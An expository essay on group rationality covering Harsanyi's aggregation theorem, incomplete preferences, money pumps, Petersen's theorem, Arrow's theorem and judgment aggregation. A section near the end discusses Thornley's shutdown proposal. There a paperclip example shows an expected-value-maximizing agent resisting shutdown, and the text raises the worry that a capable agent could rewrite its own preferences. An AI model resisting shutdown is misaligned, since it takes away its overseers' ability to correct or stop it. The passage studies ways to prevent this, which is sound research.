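A different objection directly concerns the group's choices. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article, argued that a society can reasonably care about fairness in a way that the theorem rules out. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal claims to something they can't divide, and the society is indifferent about which of them gets it. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Alice. But a society that maximizes expected utility must be indifferent between these two options,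 because the expected utility of the toss is the average of two equal numbers.

Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality, and that we should hold decisions on behalf of society to at least the same standards as personal ones. On this view, tossing a coin can be better than choosing directly only if it makes a difference to someone, for example by preventing favouritism or resentment.

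Diamond's position also implies that a society that prefers a coin toss to giving Alice the prize would want to toss again if the coin came up in her favour, and so would never hand over the prize. To avoid this, the society has to remember that it has already tossed the coin, so its choices depend on its history.

In *Social welfare functions and fairness*, Karni (1996) removes the difficulty by including the procedure in the outcome. He repeats Mark Machina's example of a mother with two children and one ticket to Disney World. She could toss a coin in another room and announce the result, or toss it in front of them. The children's chances are the same either way, but they may care whether they can see that the procedure is fair.

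In one of Karni's illustrations, each person's utility is the square root of their chance of getting the prize. If Alice is given the prize outright, the utilities are 1 and 0, for a total of 1. A fair coin toss gives each person about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. The society can therefore prefer a fair toss while still maximizing a weighted sum. This seems a good answer when people care about the procedure. If they care only about the prize, their utilities give the society no reason to toss the coin, and the disagreement between Diamond and Harsanyi remains.

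In the pizza contract, the pair toss the coin only to share the gain between them. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the pair's utility has the same expected value of 3.072 whether or not David keeps his veto.

### How insurance keeps the weights fixed

People can also use insurance to make the group maximize a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, without agreeing on a joint plan. In the earlier pepper market, Alice and Bob's response to a later offer depended on who took the first deal, because Alice had 50.2% of the wealth if she took it and 43.9% if Bob did.

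Suppose they know that the deal is coming and think they are equally likely to get it. They could agree to transfer goods afterward so that Alice has 47% of the wealth, whoever gets the deal. Alice would then end up with 83.1 peppers and 27.6 mushrooms, and Bob with 46.9 peppers and 62.4 mushrooms. Both dislike risk, so they prefer this to the gamble. To each of them, the agreement is worth about as much as having 0.2% more of both goods.

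With this division of wealth, a mushroom is worth 1.503 peppers. When the outsider offers 1.5 peppers for a mushroom, the market now refuses no matter who took the first deal. As long as Alice and Bob keep dividing their wealth this way, they act like a single agent with the utility function:

0.49 ln(total peppers) + 0.51 ln(total mushrooms)

This function depends only on the market's total holdings, so an outsider no longer needs to know the market's history. The example supports Soares's view that people have a reason to remove path dependence, but the reason can be weak, since a gain of 0.2% might not cover the cost of drawing up the contract.

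Economists say that markets are complete when people can buy a contract for every possible event that pays out only if the event happens. If everyone has the same beliefs, people trade these contracts until the following condition holds in every possible state of the world s:

w₁ × u₁′(x₁(s)) = w₂ × u₂′(x₂(s))

Here xᵢ(s) is what person i consumes in state s, and uᵢ′ is the extra utility from consuming a little more. If a recession makes an extra dollar 10% more valuable to Alice, it must do the same for Bob. Otherwise, one of them would sell the other insurance against recessions. *Aggregation notes* calls combining people into one consumer trivial in this case, because changes in the value of an extra dollar are the same for everyone.

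*Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) traces this line of work from Kenneth Arrow's 1953 analysis of markets under uncertainty, through Karl Borch's results on efficient risk sharing, to Robert Wilson's 1968 theory of syndicates. A syndicate is a group that makes a risky decision together and shares the proceeds. If its members have the same beliefs and divide every possible payoff efficiently using fixed weights, the syndicate has its own utility function over total payoffs. The utility of a total payoff is the largest weighted sum of the members' utilities that can be achieved by dividing it among them. The theory is more complicated when beliefs differ, and *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result for that case.

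For example, suppose each of two partners has the utility function −e^(−x/t), where x is money and t measures how much risk the partner can tolerate. Alice's t is $10,000 and Bob's is $30,000. They can bet on a fair coin toss that pays $20,000 if they win and costs $12,000 if they lose. Neither would take the whole bet alone, although Bob would come close. But if Alice takes a quarter of it and Bob three quarters, her share is worth about $220 to her and his is worth about $660 to him. The syndicate acts like one person whose t is $40,000, the sum of theirs.

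With these utility functions, the weights affect how much money the partners pay each other, but not which bets they accept together. For most other utility functions, the weights affect both.

In 1982, George Constantinides used complete markets to justify models with a single consumer even when people's tastes differ too much for Gorman's conditions to hold. This consumer's utility function is a weighted sum of people's own utility functions, with weights that depend on how wealth was distributed when people made their contracts. A later shock does not change the weights, because people have insured against it, but a tax that nobody had considered possible could. Kirman could therefore be right that a representative agent may no longer represent people after a change in policy.

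### Where the weights come from

We can't work out the weights from the members' utility functions alone, because the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary. "Everyone has equal weight" means nothing until we choose a scale for each person. In the dialogue, Wentworth objects that this leaves no obvious way for a group to decide which offers to accept. Soares agrees that utilities alone aren't enough to decide, and says that we also need to know what each member considers fair.

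He hopes there is a standard answer that doesn't depend on the scale. His example is the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. He suggests that each player should get a utility halfway between their best and worst deals. In his earlier example, this gives Alice and Bob one extra pepper each, if each pepper is worth the same as the last.

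The halfway rule works less well for the pizza contract. David can gain at most 0.072 if John must end up no worse off than he would without a contract, and John can gain at most 0.096 under the same condition for David. The halfway rule would give David a gain of 0.036 and John a gain of 0.048. But if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 17/18, David still gains 0.036 and John gains 0.072. The rule therefore also needs a way to share what is left over.

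Economists have proposed several complete rules. John Nash's 1950 solution chooses the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains, which here gives exactly those gains of 0.036 and 0.072. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that people's gains should be proportional to the most each could have gained, which would give David about 0.043 and John about 0.058. A rule that makes the gains equal would give each of them 0.048, but unlike the other two rules, it depends on the scale of each person's utilities.

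Another approach is to put everyone's utilities on a common scale, for instance by setting each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, and then add them up. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes this as one way to reach a compromise. John's and David's utilities both range from 0 to 4, so this would give them equal weights. Pepperoni would then beat anchovy by 2.5 to 2, and both men would always give up their vetoes.

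The other three rules lead to agreements on the same straight edge of the graph, where David's weight is 2/3 and anchovy ties with pepperoni. They differ only in how often David should give up his veto. A group's utility function therefore doesn't always determine how its members share their gains. In markets where the edge is curved, each way of sharing the gains requires different weights, so the members' ideas about fairness would affect every later choice the group makes.

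Bargaining power also affects the outcome, because under Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, what each person gets depends on what would happen if they failed to agree. If David could easily buy his own anchovy pizza, he would need a contract less and could ask for more. Soares's argument therefore gives us reason to expect that competent participants will act as one agent, but we can't predict that agent's preferences from the participants' tastes alone.

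### Bacteria, people and actual markets

In the dialogue, Wentworth says that the argument about side payments partly changed his mind, but he still defends weak efficiency as a description of many real systems. The pancreas and the thalamus, a part of the brain, both use the molecule ATP for energy, but they can't reason about bargaining, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to arrange side payments in ATP. Wentworth expects to learn about intelligence from how such organs interact, and from how a bacterium distributes energy among its internal processes, which he compares to a market.

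Soares accepts that many existing systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he doesn't think this tells us much about very capable AI. He remarks that it is no coincidence that AI, unlike pancreases, threatens humanity's survival. Wentworth disagrees, partly because he wants to know what human values are. He thinks this requires a theory of how people actually behave, and he bets that weak efficiency describes most people better than a utility function does.

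He similarly says that even the best financial markets consist of poorly coordinated people, who might not use logical decision theory even if they knew about it. These claims are compatible with Soares's argument, which is about what sufficiently competent participants would do.

After publishing the contract argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth said in the comments that he would be very curious to know whether competition had already led traders to make the agreements that would turn a market into something close to a utility maximizer. He noted that markets are not perfectly efficient, since the trading firm Renaissance makes far more money than its employees and capital could earn elsewhere, but he considered efficiency a very good approximation for many purposes.

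## The case that avoiding waste does not require one utility function

Thornley agrees that John and David miss sure gains when each vetoes any pizza he likes less than the one they have. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he blames this on their veto rule, which they apply to one offer at a time, and not on the gaps in their preferences. He argues that an agent that plans ahead can keep the gaps and avoid the waste.

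He proposed the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for people who can't settle on one set of probabilities. Under this rule, an agent with several utility functions looks at every series of trades it could make. It rules out a series if another ends with something at least as good according to every utility function and better according to at least one. It then picks any of the remaining series, perhaps at random.

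### Two series of offers

Philosophers use two series of offers to test incomplete preferences, and the pizza example can illustrate both. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank anchovy against either topping.

In the first series, the pair starts with a pepperoni pizza. Somebody offers to swap it for anchovy and, if they accept, to swap the anchovy for mushroom. In the second series, they start with mushroom, and the offers are anchovy and then pepperoni. Philosophers call both series money pumps, although in the second the pair risks only missing a sure gain. The table shows which pizza they could end up with.

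| How the pair chooses | Pepperoni, then offers of anchovy and mushroom | Mushroom, then offers of anchovy and pepperoni |
|---|---|---|
| Either man can veto each offer | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| They toss a coin over each unranked offer | Pepperoni, anchovy or mushroom | Mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni |
| Caprice Rule | Pepperoni or anchovy | Anchovy or pepperoni |
| They plan ahead with a utility function that puts pepperoni above anchovy | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
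| They plan ahead with a utility function that puts anchovy above pepperoni | Anchovy | Anchovy |

Under the Caprice Rule, the pair never ends up with mushroom, because both men prefer pepperoni and could have had it. In the first series, they must therefore refuse mushroom if they have given up pepperoni, and in the second they must accept anchovy.

A utility maximizer that considered anchovy and pepperoni equally good could end up with the same pizzas as a Caprice agent. But no utility function can represent how a Caprice agent chooses when offered two pizzas at a time. It may choose either one when given mushroom and anchovy, or anchovy and pepperoni, but it always chooses pepperoni over mushroom.

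The rule requires an agent to remember its past choices. An agent with an anchovy pizza may swap it for mushroom if it started with anchovy, but not if it gave up pepperoni to get the anchovy. Some philosophers consider it irrational for preferences to depend on the past in this way. Thornley (2025) replies in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that what matters for designing AI is whether a machine can make a plan and stick to it, and that machines clearly can.

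This agent can also stick to a plan more easily than one with circular preferences, which can escape a money pump only by turning down something it strictly prefers. A Caprice agent uses its past choices only to decide between options it doesn't rank, so it can follow its plan without turning down an option it prefers.

### Keeping what you have

The veto rule amounts to keeping the status quo unless something else is clearly better. The economist Michael Mandler had already argued that this policy can produce choices that look inconsistent without exposing anyone to a money pump.

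In *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, a chapter of his book *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler (2025) considers people who think several utility functions are reasonable. They can say which options they prefer to their current position, but they have no single rate at which they would exchange one good for another. They give up a unit of one good only for a large amount of another.

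Suppose Alice thinks it is equally reasonable to value a mushroom at one pepper or at two. She will sell a mushroom only for two peppers or more, and buy a mushroom only for one pepper or less. No series of these trades can leave her with the same number of mushrooms and fewer peppers.

But she can still miss a sure gain, since she would turn down the chance to sell a mushroom for 1.5 peppers and then buy one back for 1.2. Thornley adds that some choices have no obvious status quo.

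### What an agent can foresee

The Caprice Rule helps only if the agent knows what offers may come. Thornley uses this limit to argue against the view that waste puts pressure on agents to complete their preferences. An agent that foresees the offers can avoid the loss by planning, while one that doesn't won't know it has missed anything and so has no reason to change. He compares the second agent to someone who passes up a lottery ticket without knowing it would have won.

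The pressure could instead come from outside, if a designer or evolution sets a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Thornley accepts that completing those preferences can then be useful, but says it isn't always.

Suppose a machine must choose between mushroom and anchovy. Half the time, choosing anchovy would lead to an offer of pepperoni. The other half of the time, choosing mushroom would lead to an offer of a larger anchovy pizza. If the machine chooses mushroom with probability p, its chance of missing a sure gain is:

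0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

The designer can't improve on this by changing p. If the first situation happened 60% of the time, making the machine always choose anchovy would lower the chance to 40%, but giving the machine foresight would lower the chance to zero.

Wentworth answered that an agent that plans ahead may still not know which offers it will get. Thornley therefore extended the rule to gambles. Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza, and they know that if they swap it for anchovy, they will be offered pepperoni with probability r. If they plan to accept that offer, David's expected utility from the swap is 3 − r, compared with 1 for keeping mushroom. John's is 1 + 2r, compared with 2. When r is at least a half, David gains and John doesn't lose, so they must make the swap. When r is lower, John would lose, so they may choose either option.

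A commenter objected that keeping mushroom is a mistake even when r is low. Swapping leads either to pepperoni, which the pair prefers to mushroom, or to anchovy, which it doesn't rank below mushroom. Thornley replied that the principle behind this objection produces circular preferences.

To see why, suppose Alice doesn't rank a job as an accountant against a job as a musician, even if the salary of either changes by $1,000. She also has two options that depend on a coin toss:

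- Option X: a musician's job with a pay cut if the coin lands heads, or an accountant's job with a raise if it lands tails.
- Option Y: an accountant's job with a pay cut if the coin lands heads, or a musician's job with a raise if it lands tails.

According to the commenter's principle, she should prefer the ordinary musician's job to X, because the job is better than what X gives her if the coin lands heads and unranked against it if the coin lands tails. By the same reasoning, she should prefer X to the ordinary accountant's job, the accountant's job to Y, and Y to the ordinary musician's job, so her preferences would form a cycle.

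### Petersen's theorem

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a more general result. It builds on a rule called strong maximality, which Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent using this rule first discards every option that is strictly worse than another, then any option it considers exactly as good as one already discarded.

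Bradley proved that the rule always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if its preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. This requirement is weaker than transitivity.

Petersen adapted the rule to series of choices and called the result dynamic strong maximality. A plan is permissible at a given point if:

1. it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
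2. no other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy earlier.

Suppose John and David have given up pepperoni for anchovy, and somebody offers them mushroom. Keeping anchovy and accepting mushroom both meet the first condition, because John and David, as a pair, don't rank the two toppings. But at the start, when pepperoni was available, ending up with anchovy was acceptable and ending up with mushroom was not, so the second condition rules out mushroom. The second condition only decides between options that the agent doesn't rank, so it never makes the agent choose against its own preferences.

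Petersen proved that if an agent knows which choices it will face, this rule leads only to outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start. The agent therefore never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, which makes it strongly efficient without a utility function.

For choices under uncertainty, he proved that the agent's earlier and later judgments agree. If a plan is permissible at the start, the rest of it stays permissible as events unfold, and the agent never switches to a plan that it would have rejected at the start. For agents that make a new plan at each step, the proof requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this condition for agents that reason backwards from their last choice.

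The theorem assumes that there are finitely many plans and that the agent's preferences do not change. It also assumes that the agent has a single set of probabilities and uses them to average over the possible results of each plan. If the agent's beliefs about the future are wrong, it may miss gains, but so may a utility maximizer with the same beliefs.

### Whether the gaps fill in

One commenter suggested that the Caprice Rule only delays the completion of an agent's preferences, because each choice between unranked options adds a new preference. Thornley agreed that enough choices could complete the preferences, but said this might take a very long time or never happen. He said the agent also wouldn't object to someone filling in the missing preferences, because everything it did afterwards would be something it was already willing to do. This worried him more, and he called it a serious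 limitation.

Petersen argues that the choices don't create preferences. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it might choose the water next time.

He also proved limits on how far the gaps can close when an agent discovers choices it had never considered. No gaps close if these choices lead only to outcomes it already knew about. If the outcomes fall into separate classes, with every pair ranked within a class and none ranked across classes, discovering new outcomes may close some gaps but not all of them. For example, if an agent ranked pizzas with the same topping by size but never compared pizzas with different toppings, its choice between the largest pizzas of each topping would always remain open.

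Thornley's shutdown proposal fits this limit because it has separate classes, but most groups don't fit it. John and David both rank sausage above anchovy and mushroom, so the three can't be in separate classes, but together they don't rank anchovy against mushroom. The same thing happens in any group where one outcome would be better for everyone than two others that the group doesn't rank against each other.

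Another commenter thought that an agent with gaps in its preferences must be very close to a utility maximizer, since it needs only a tie-breaking rule to become one. But unranked options needn't be nearly equal. A Caprice agent may refuse to pay anything to make anchovy more likely than pepperoni, and still refuse if the anchovy pizza becomes larger. A utility maximizer that valued the original pizzas equally would pay a little for a better chance of the larger one. A designer could easily give the agent a permanent tie-breaking rule that ranks everything, but the agent doesn't need one to avoid waste.

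Wentworth also objected that small decision trees, which are diagrams of an agent's possible choices, are a poor model of the real world because they leave out most of the trades an agent could make. Petersen replied that his theorem applies to finite trees of any size. Wentworth's other objection was that an agent following Petersen's rule in effect completes its preferences when it picks a plan at the start, and then acts on them. Petersen answered that the agent might pick a different plan if it faced the same options again.

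The earlier pizza example, with three random offers, helps show what is still in dispute. Both men do better giving up their vetoes than keeping them, so the Caprice Rule excludes the plan where both keep them. It permits the plan where both give them up, and also the plan where only John does, which is better for David and worse for John.

If the pair can also choose between plans at random, then by the earlier convexity argument, any plan the Caprice Rule permits maximizes a weighted sum of the men's utilities. Anyone watching the pair carry out one plan could therefore find a utility function that fits the pair's responses.

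Wentworth is right that avoiding waste makes the pair act like a single utility maximizer while it follows the plan. But Thornley and Petersen are right that the pair needn't have had that utility function beforehand and may act on a different one next time, so an observer who used the first function to predict the next plan could easily be wrong.

### What a group would need

Members of a group have to trust each other to follow the Caprice Rule, a problem that a single agent does not have. If John and David start with mushroom, they can both gain by switching to anchovy and then to pepperoni. But the first switch lowers John's utility from 2 to 1, so he will agree to it only if he expects David to agree to the second. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni, so once they have anchovy he would like to stop.

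The Caprice Rule allows them to stop there, because the pair doesn't rank anchovy below mushroom. Stopping there leaves John worse off than when he started, so he needs a binding promise from David about the second step. This promise is more limited than Wentworth and Lorell's contract, since it covers one expected series of offers and doesn't require the pair to rank all five pizzas. In the comments on his article, Petersen similarly distinguishes a group from a single agent with incomplete preferences.

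Group members also care about how they choose between the plans that the rule permits. Suppose Alice and Bob can eat at one of three restaurants. The first gives them utilities of 10 and 0, the second gives them 0 and 10, and the third gives them 8 each. The rule permits all three. If they pick one at random, each has an expected utility of 6, so both would rather agree to go to the third. To avoid this kind of waste, a group has to compare ways of choosing as well as final outcomes. This brings it closer to maximizing a weighted sum, although it still doesn't need to use the same weights every time.

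### Machines that don't resist shutdown

Thornley's proposed solution to the shutdown problem requires incomplete preferences. He had proved that, under certain conditions, an agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that under these conditions an agent tries to cause its own shutdown if it expects to do better that way, and tries to prevent shutdown if it expects to do better by staying on.

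Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between possible lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives up anything merely to change how likely it is to be shut down at each time.

For example, suppose an agent wants to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of being shut down early, after making one paperclip, and a 10% chance of being shut down later, after making three. If it resists, the chance of an early shutdown falls to 10%, but it makes one fewer paperclip in each case, so none if shutdown comes early and two if it comes late. An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist, because it would make 1.8 on average instead of 1.2. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because it makes one more paperclip that way whether shutdown comes early or late.

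In practice, every action leaves some chance of shutdown at each time, so the agent never has to choose between lives whose lengths are certain. Thornley says its preferences will therefore be complete when people use it. It will act like a utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it is shut down. The gaps in its preferences are still essential because they make the agent ignore its influence on the timing.

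To train this behaviour, Thornley and his colleagues reduce an agent's reward if it keeps choosing lives of the same length, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing the length at random. Thornley reports that this worked well in simple agents trained by trial and error. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to large language models. A much more capable agent might be able to rewrite its own preferences, and the argument with Wentworth is partly about whether it would then have any reason to remove the gaps.

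## Voting bodies and organizations as agents

The pizza committees described so far made a change only if every member accepted it. Many real groups let a majority decide instead, which can make their preferences circular rather than incomplete. The same three people can behave quite differently under different rules.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share a pizza, and each topping is worth this many dollars to them:

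| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Carol | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 5 |

If each of them has a veto, they leave all three toppings unranked, because every swap hurts somebody. If they maximize the total, which is a weighted sum with equal weights, they rank anchovy first, mushroom second and pepperoni third.

If Alice, Bob and Carol choose a pizza by majority, they prefer mushroom to pepperoni (Alice and Carol), pepperoni to anchovy (Alice and Bob), and anchovy to mushroom (Bob and Carol). Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785.

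An outsider can pump money out of this majority. Suppose the three start with anchovy and pay for swaps from a fund they own equally, so a $1 fee costs each of them about 33 cents.

| Swap offered for $1 | In favour | Against | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovy for pepperoni | Alice, Bob | Carol | $1 |
| Pepperoni for mushroom | Alice, Carol | Bob | $2 |
| Mushroom for anchovy | Bob, Carol | Alice | $3 |

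After three votes they have the pizza they started with and $3 less.

The pump works only if they judge each offer on its own. Suppose they know that all three offers are coming, and that the outsider will leave if they refuse one. They can see that a majority would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means paying $2 to go from pepperoni back to anchovy. Alice and Bob therefore vote against the second offer, and the group stops at pepperoni, having paid $1. Foresight protects the group from the pump, but the group still ends up with the topping that has the lowest total value.

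### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He asked which rules can turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, when there are more than two options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- The rule works whatever the members' rankings are.
- The group's ranking is always complete and transitive, with ties allowed.
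- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the members rank those two.

Majority voting fails only the second condition. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each member's ranking, fails only the last. Suppose three people rank mushroom first, pepperoni second and anchovy third, while two others rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. With two points for first place and one for second, pepperoni beats mushroom by 7 to 6. If the restaurant runs out of anchovy, first place is worth one point and mushroom wins by 3 to 2. The group has a consistent ranking for each menu, but its order of two options can change when a third is added or removed.

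Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings and ignores how strongly people feel. The totals in the pizza table include strength of preference. If anchovy were worth $2 to Carol instead of $4, she would rank the toppings in the same order, but the total for anchovy would fall to 3 and the group would choose mushroom. No rule based only on rankings could distinguish these two cases. Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids Arrow's conclusion because it takes strength of preference into account.

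Arrow left it out on purpose because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. This objection, like the dispute over what the numbers in Harsanyi's theorem measure, matters more for ethics than for whether a group behaves like one agent.

In 1954 James Buchanan objected that Arrow was demanding from groups a kind of rationality that only individuals have. Arrow later defended transitivity on the different ground that it prevents a group's choice from depending on the path taken to reach it. The money pump supports this defense, because the members pay the outsider's fees themselves and so have a reason to avoid circular preferences even if they don't think of their group as a rational being.

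A weaker requirement is that the group's strict preferences be transitive, but not necessarily its ties. Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, the only rules that meet this requirement are those in which a fixed set of members must all agree before the group prefers anything, so each of them has a veto. This set has one member in a dictatorship and includes everyone in Wentworth's committee.

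### How far a chair can steer a majority

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol vote between two toppings, then between the winner and the third. The topping left out of the first vote will win. If they start with mushroom and pepperoni, for example, mushroom wins the first vote and then loses to anchovy. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the topping, provided the others vote for what they like better each time.

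This power is much greater when the options can vary in several ways at once, as budgets do. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that a series of majority votes can then usually lead from almost any option to almost any other, even to one that everybody likes less than the original option. He assumed only that people's utility functions are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally.

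For example, suppose each of the three has $30 and cares only about her or his own money. A chair makes three proposals, each of which destroys some of it:

| | Alice | Bob | Carol | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $30 | $30 | $30 | |
| First proposal | $31 | $31 | $0 | Alice, Bob |
| Second proposal | $32 | $0 | $1 | Alice, Carol |
| Third proposal | $0 | $1 | $2 | Bob, Carol |

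A majority approves each step, and together the steps lead from $90 to $3. All three members would vote to return to the start, but only the chair can propose that.

Real chairs have less power than the chair in the example. Feld, Grofman and Miller found that a majority is much easier to lead towards the centre of the voters' preferences than away from it, so a plausible series of votes will probably end near the centre. The chair's power in the example also depends on voters never looking even one vote ahead.

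### How institutions prevent cycles

Majority voting produces no cycles if the members disagree along a single line. Suppose Alice wants to spend $20 on a party, Bob $30 and Carol $70, and each likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Bob and Carol prefer $30 to anything lower, and Alice and Bob prefer it to anything higher. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences of this shape, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking with the middle voter's favourite at the top, so the group has a utility function.

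Discussion may help produce such preferences. People who still disagree about how much to spend may at least come to agree that spending is the issue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues found evidence that deliberation sometimes does this.

When there are several issues, a group can vote on them separately, an arrangement that Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, analysed as an answer to McKelvey. Suppose a council has three members with these favourite budgets, in millions of dollars:

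| | Parks | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 40 |
| Bob | 20 | 10 |
| Carol | 60 | 30 |

If the voters decide parks spending alone, 20 wins, and if they decide roads spending alone, 30 wins. Nobody can get a majority to change either number on its own. But if each voter prefers budgets closer to their favourite on a graph of parks and roads spending, Alice and Bob would both rather spend 17 on parks and 28 on roads. The result is stable only because the rules don't let them propose both changes together.

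Many meetings also forbid members to revive a proposal they have just defeated, so a cycle can't repeat. Rules like these protect a group from being money-pumped. But a change in the rules could change the council's budget even if nobody's preferences changed, so an observer who inferred the council's goals from its budget would partly be describing its rules of procedure.

### Agency without a utility function

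In their 2011 book, as summarized in Moen's *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something that has beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and can act on its beliefs to achieve its goals. On their view, a group can be an agent if it forms beliefs and goals that fit together and corrects them when they conflict, even if it does not rank every pair of outcomes.

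A company may therefore be an agent even if it can't decide between expanding in Chile and in Peru. A system may also be hard to exploit without being an agent. Pettit accepts that talk about what the bond market believes or wants is only a metaphor.

It is surprisingly hard for a group to keep its beliefs consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with a court that must decide whether someone is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three judges vote as follows:

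| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the law that every judge accepts. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In this case, the court can't both follow the majority on every question and be consistent.

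The problem can also build up over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well oppose the cuts. To be taken seriously, the party must then reject that majority's view or revise one of its earlier decisions.

List and Pettit proved that a better voting rule would not solve the problem. Their theorem concerns groups that must judge at least two independent propositions, along with the claim that both are true and its negation. No rule can guarantee complete, consistent and deductively closed group judgments while meeting three conditions. Deductively closed means that the group accepts whatever follows from the judgments it has already accepted. The conditions are:

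- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of rational judgments by the members.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which judgment.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on it, and in the same way for every proposition.

The court's table shows why for three members. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have the support of exactly two judges. By anonymity and systematicity, the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to hold that the defendant is liable, which implies that there was a valid contract, and the court has rejected that.

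### What consistency costs

The escape List and Pettit discuss most is to give some propositions priority. Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes only on the contract and the breach, then draws the conclusion that follows, which is that the defendant is liable, although two of the three judges disagree. This gives up systematicity because the court treats the conclusion differently from the premises.

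The premise-based procedure can even produce a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. The first worker doubts that the device is effective, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third doubts that the loss is bearable. All three therefore oppose the purchase, but a majority of two to one accepts each premise, so under the procedure they buy the device.

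If each worker is right about her own interests, they would all have been better off refusing. So a group can have coherent beliefs and still miss a sure gain. Missing that gain is easier to accept when the members are trying to answer a question correctly, as judges are, than when they are only pursuing their own interests.

The members must also agree on which propositions are the premises. One worker may think it obvious that the company can't afford the device and conclude that the loss must be unbearable, while another first judges whether the loss is bearable and infers from that whether the company can afford the device.

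A group can also avoid contradiction by letting one person decide, which gives up anonymity, or by requiring a large majority. With k questions, the group's answers are always consistent if it accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted answer, so at least one member, whose own judgments are consistent, accepts them all. For the court's three questions, the threshold is more than two-thirds, which on a court of three means unanimity. The judges aren't unanimous on any question, so they would decide nothing. The large-majority rule avoids contradiction by leaving questions open, much as a committee with vetoes avoids money pumps by leaving options unranked.

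### Whether group agency is only a manner of speaking

List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgments can't simply reflect those of its members, because the group must sometimes hold a view that most or all of them reject. They take this as evidence that some groups have minds of their own and are literally agents.

Moen accepts the theorem but not this conclusion. He argues that we should attribute no more minds to the world than we need to explain what happens, and that the members' minds are enough. Somebody decides what the group will vote on, and the members take the procedure into account when they vote. Suppose Judge 1 most wants the defendant found not liable. Under the premise-based procedure, she can get that verdict by falsely voting that there was no valid contract. If she votes honestly, Moen would infer that she cares more about getting the contract question right. Either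 way, what the judges believe and want can explain the verdict.

Misleading votes can also give a group a belief that is unreasonable in itself. Suppose all three judges can see that the contract was valid, but two want to prevent a finding of liability. They aren't sure how their colleagues will vote on the breach, so both vote against the contract to make sure that liability is blocked. The court then declares that there was no valid contract, which none of its members believes. Someone who treated the court as a single agent would wonder how it had missed such plain evidence.

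Moen therefore considers group agency a useful fiction at best. Scholars of international relations, for example, often model a country as one agent without believing it is one.

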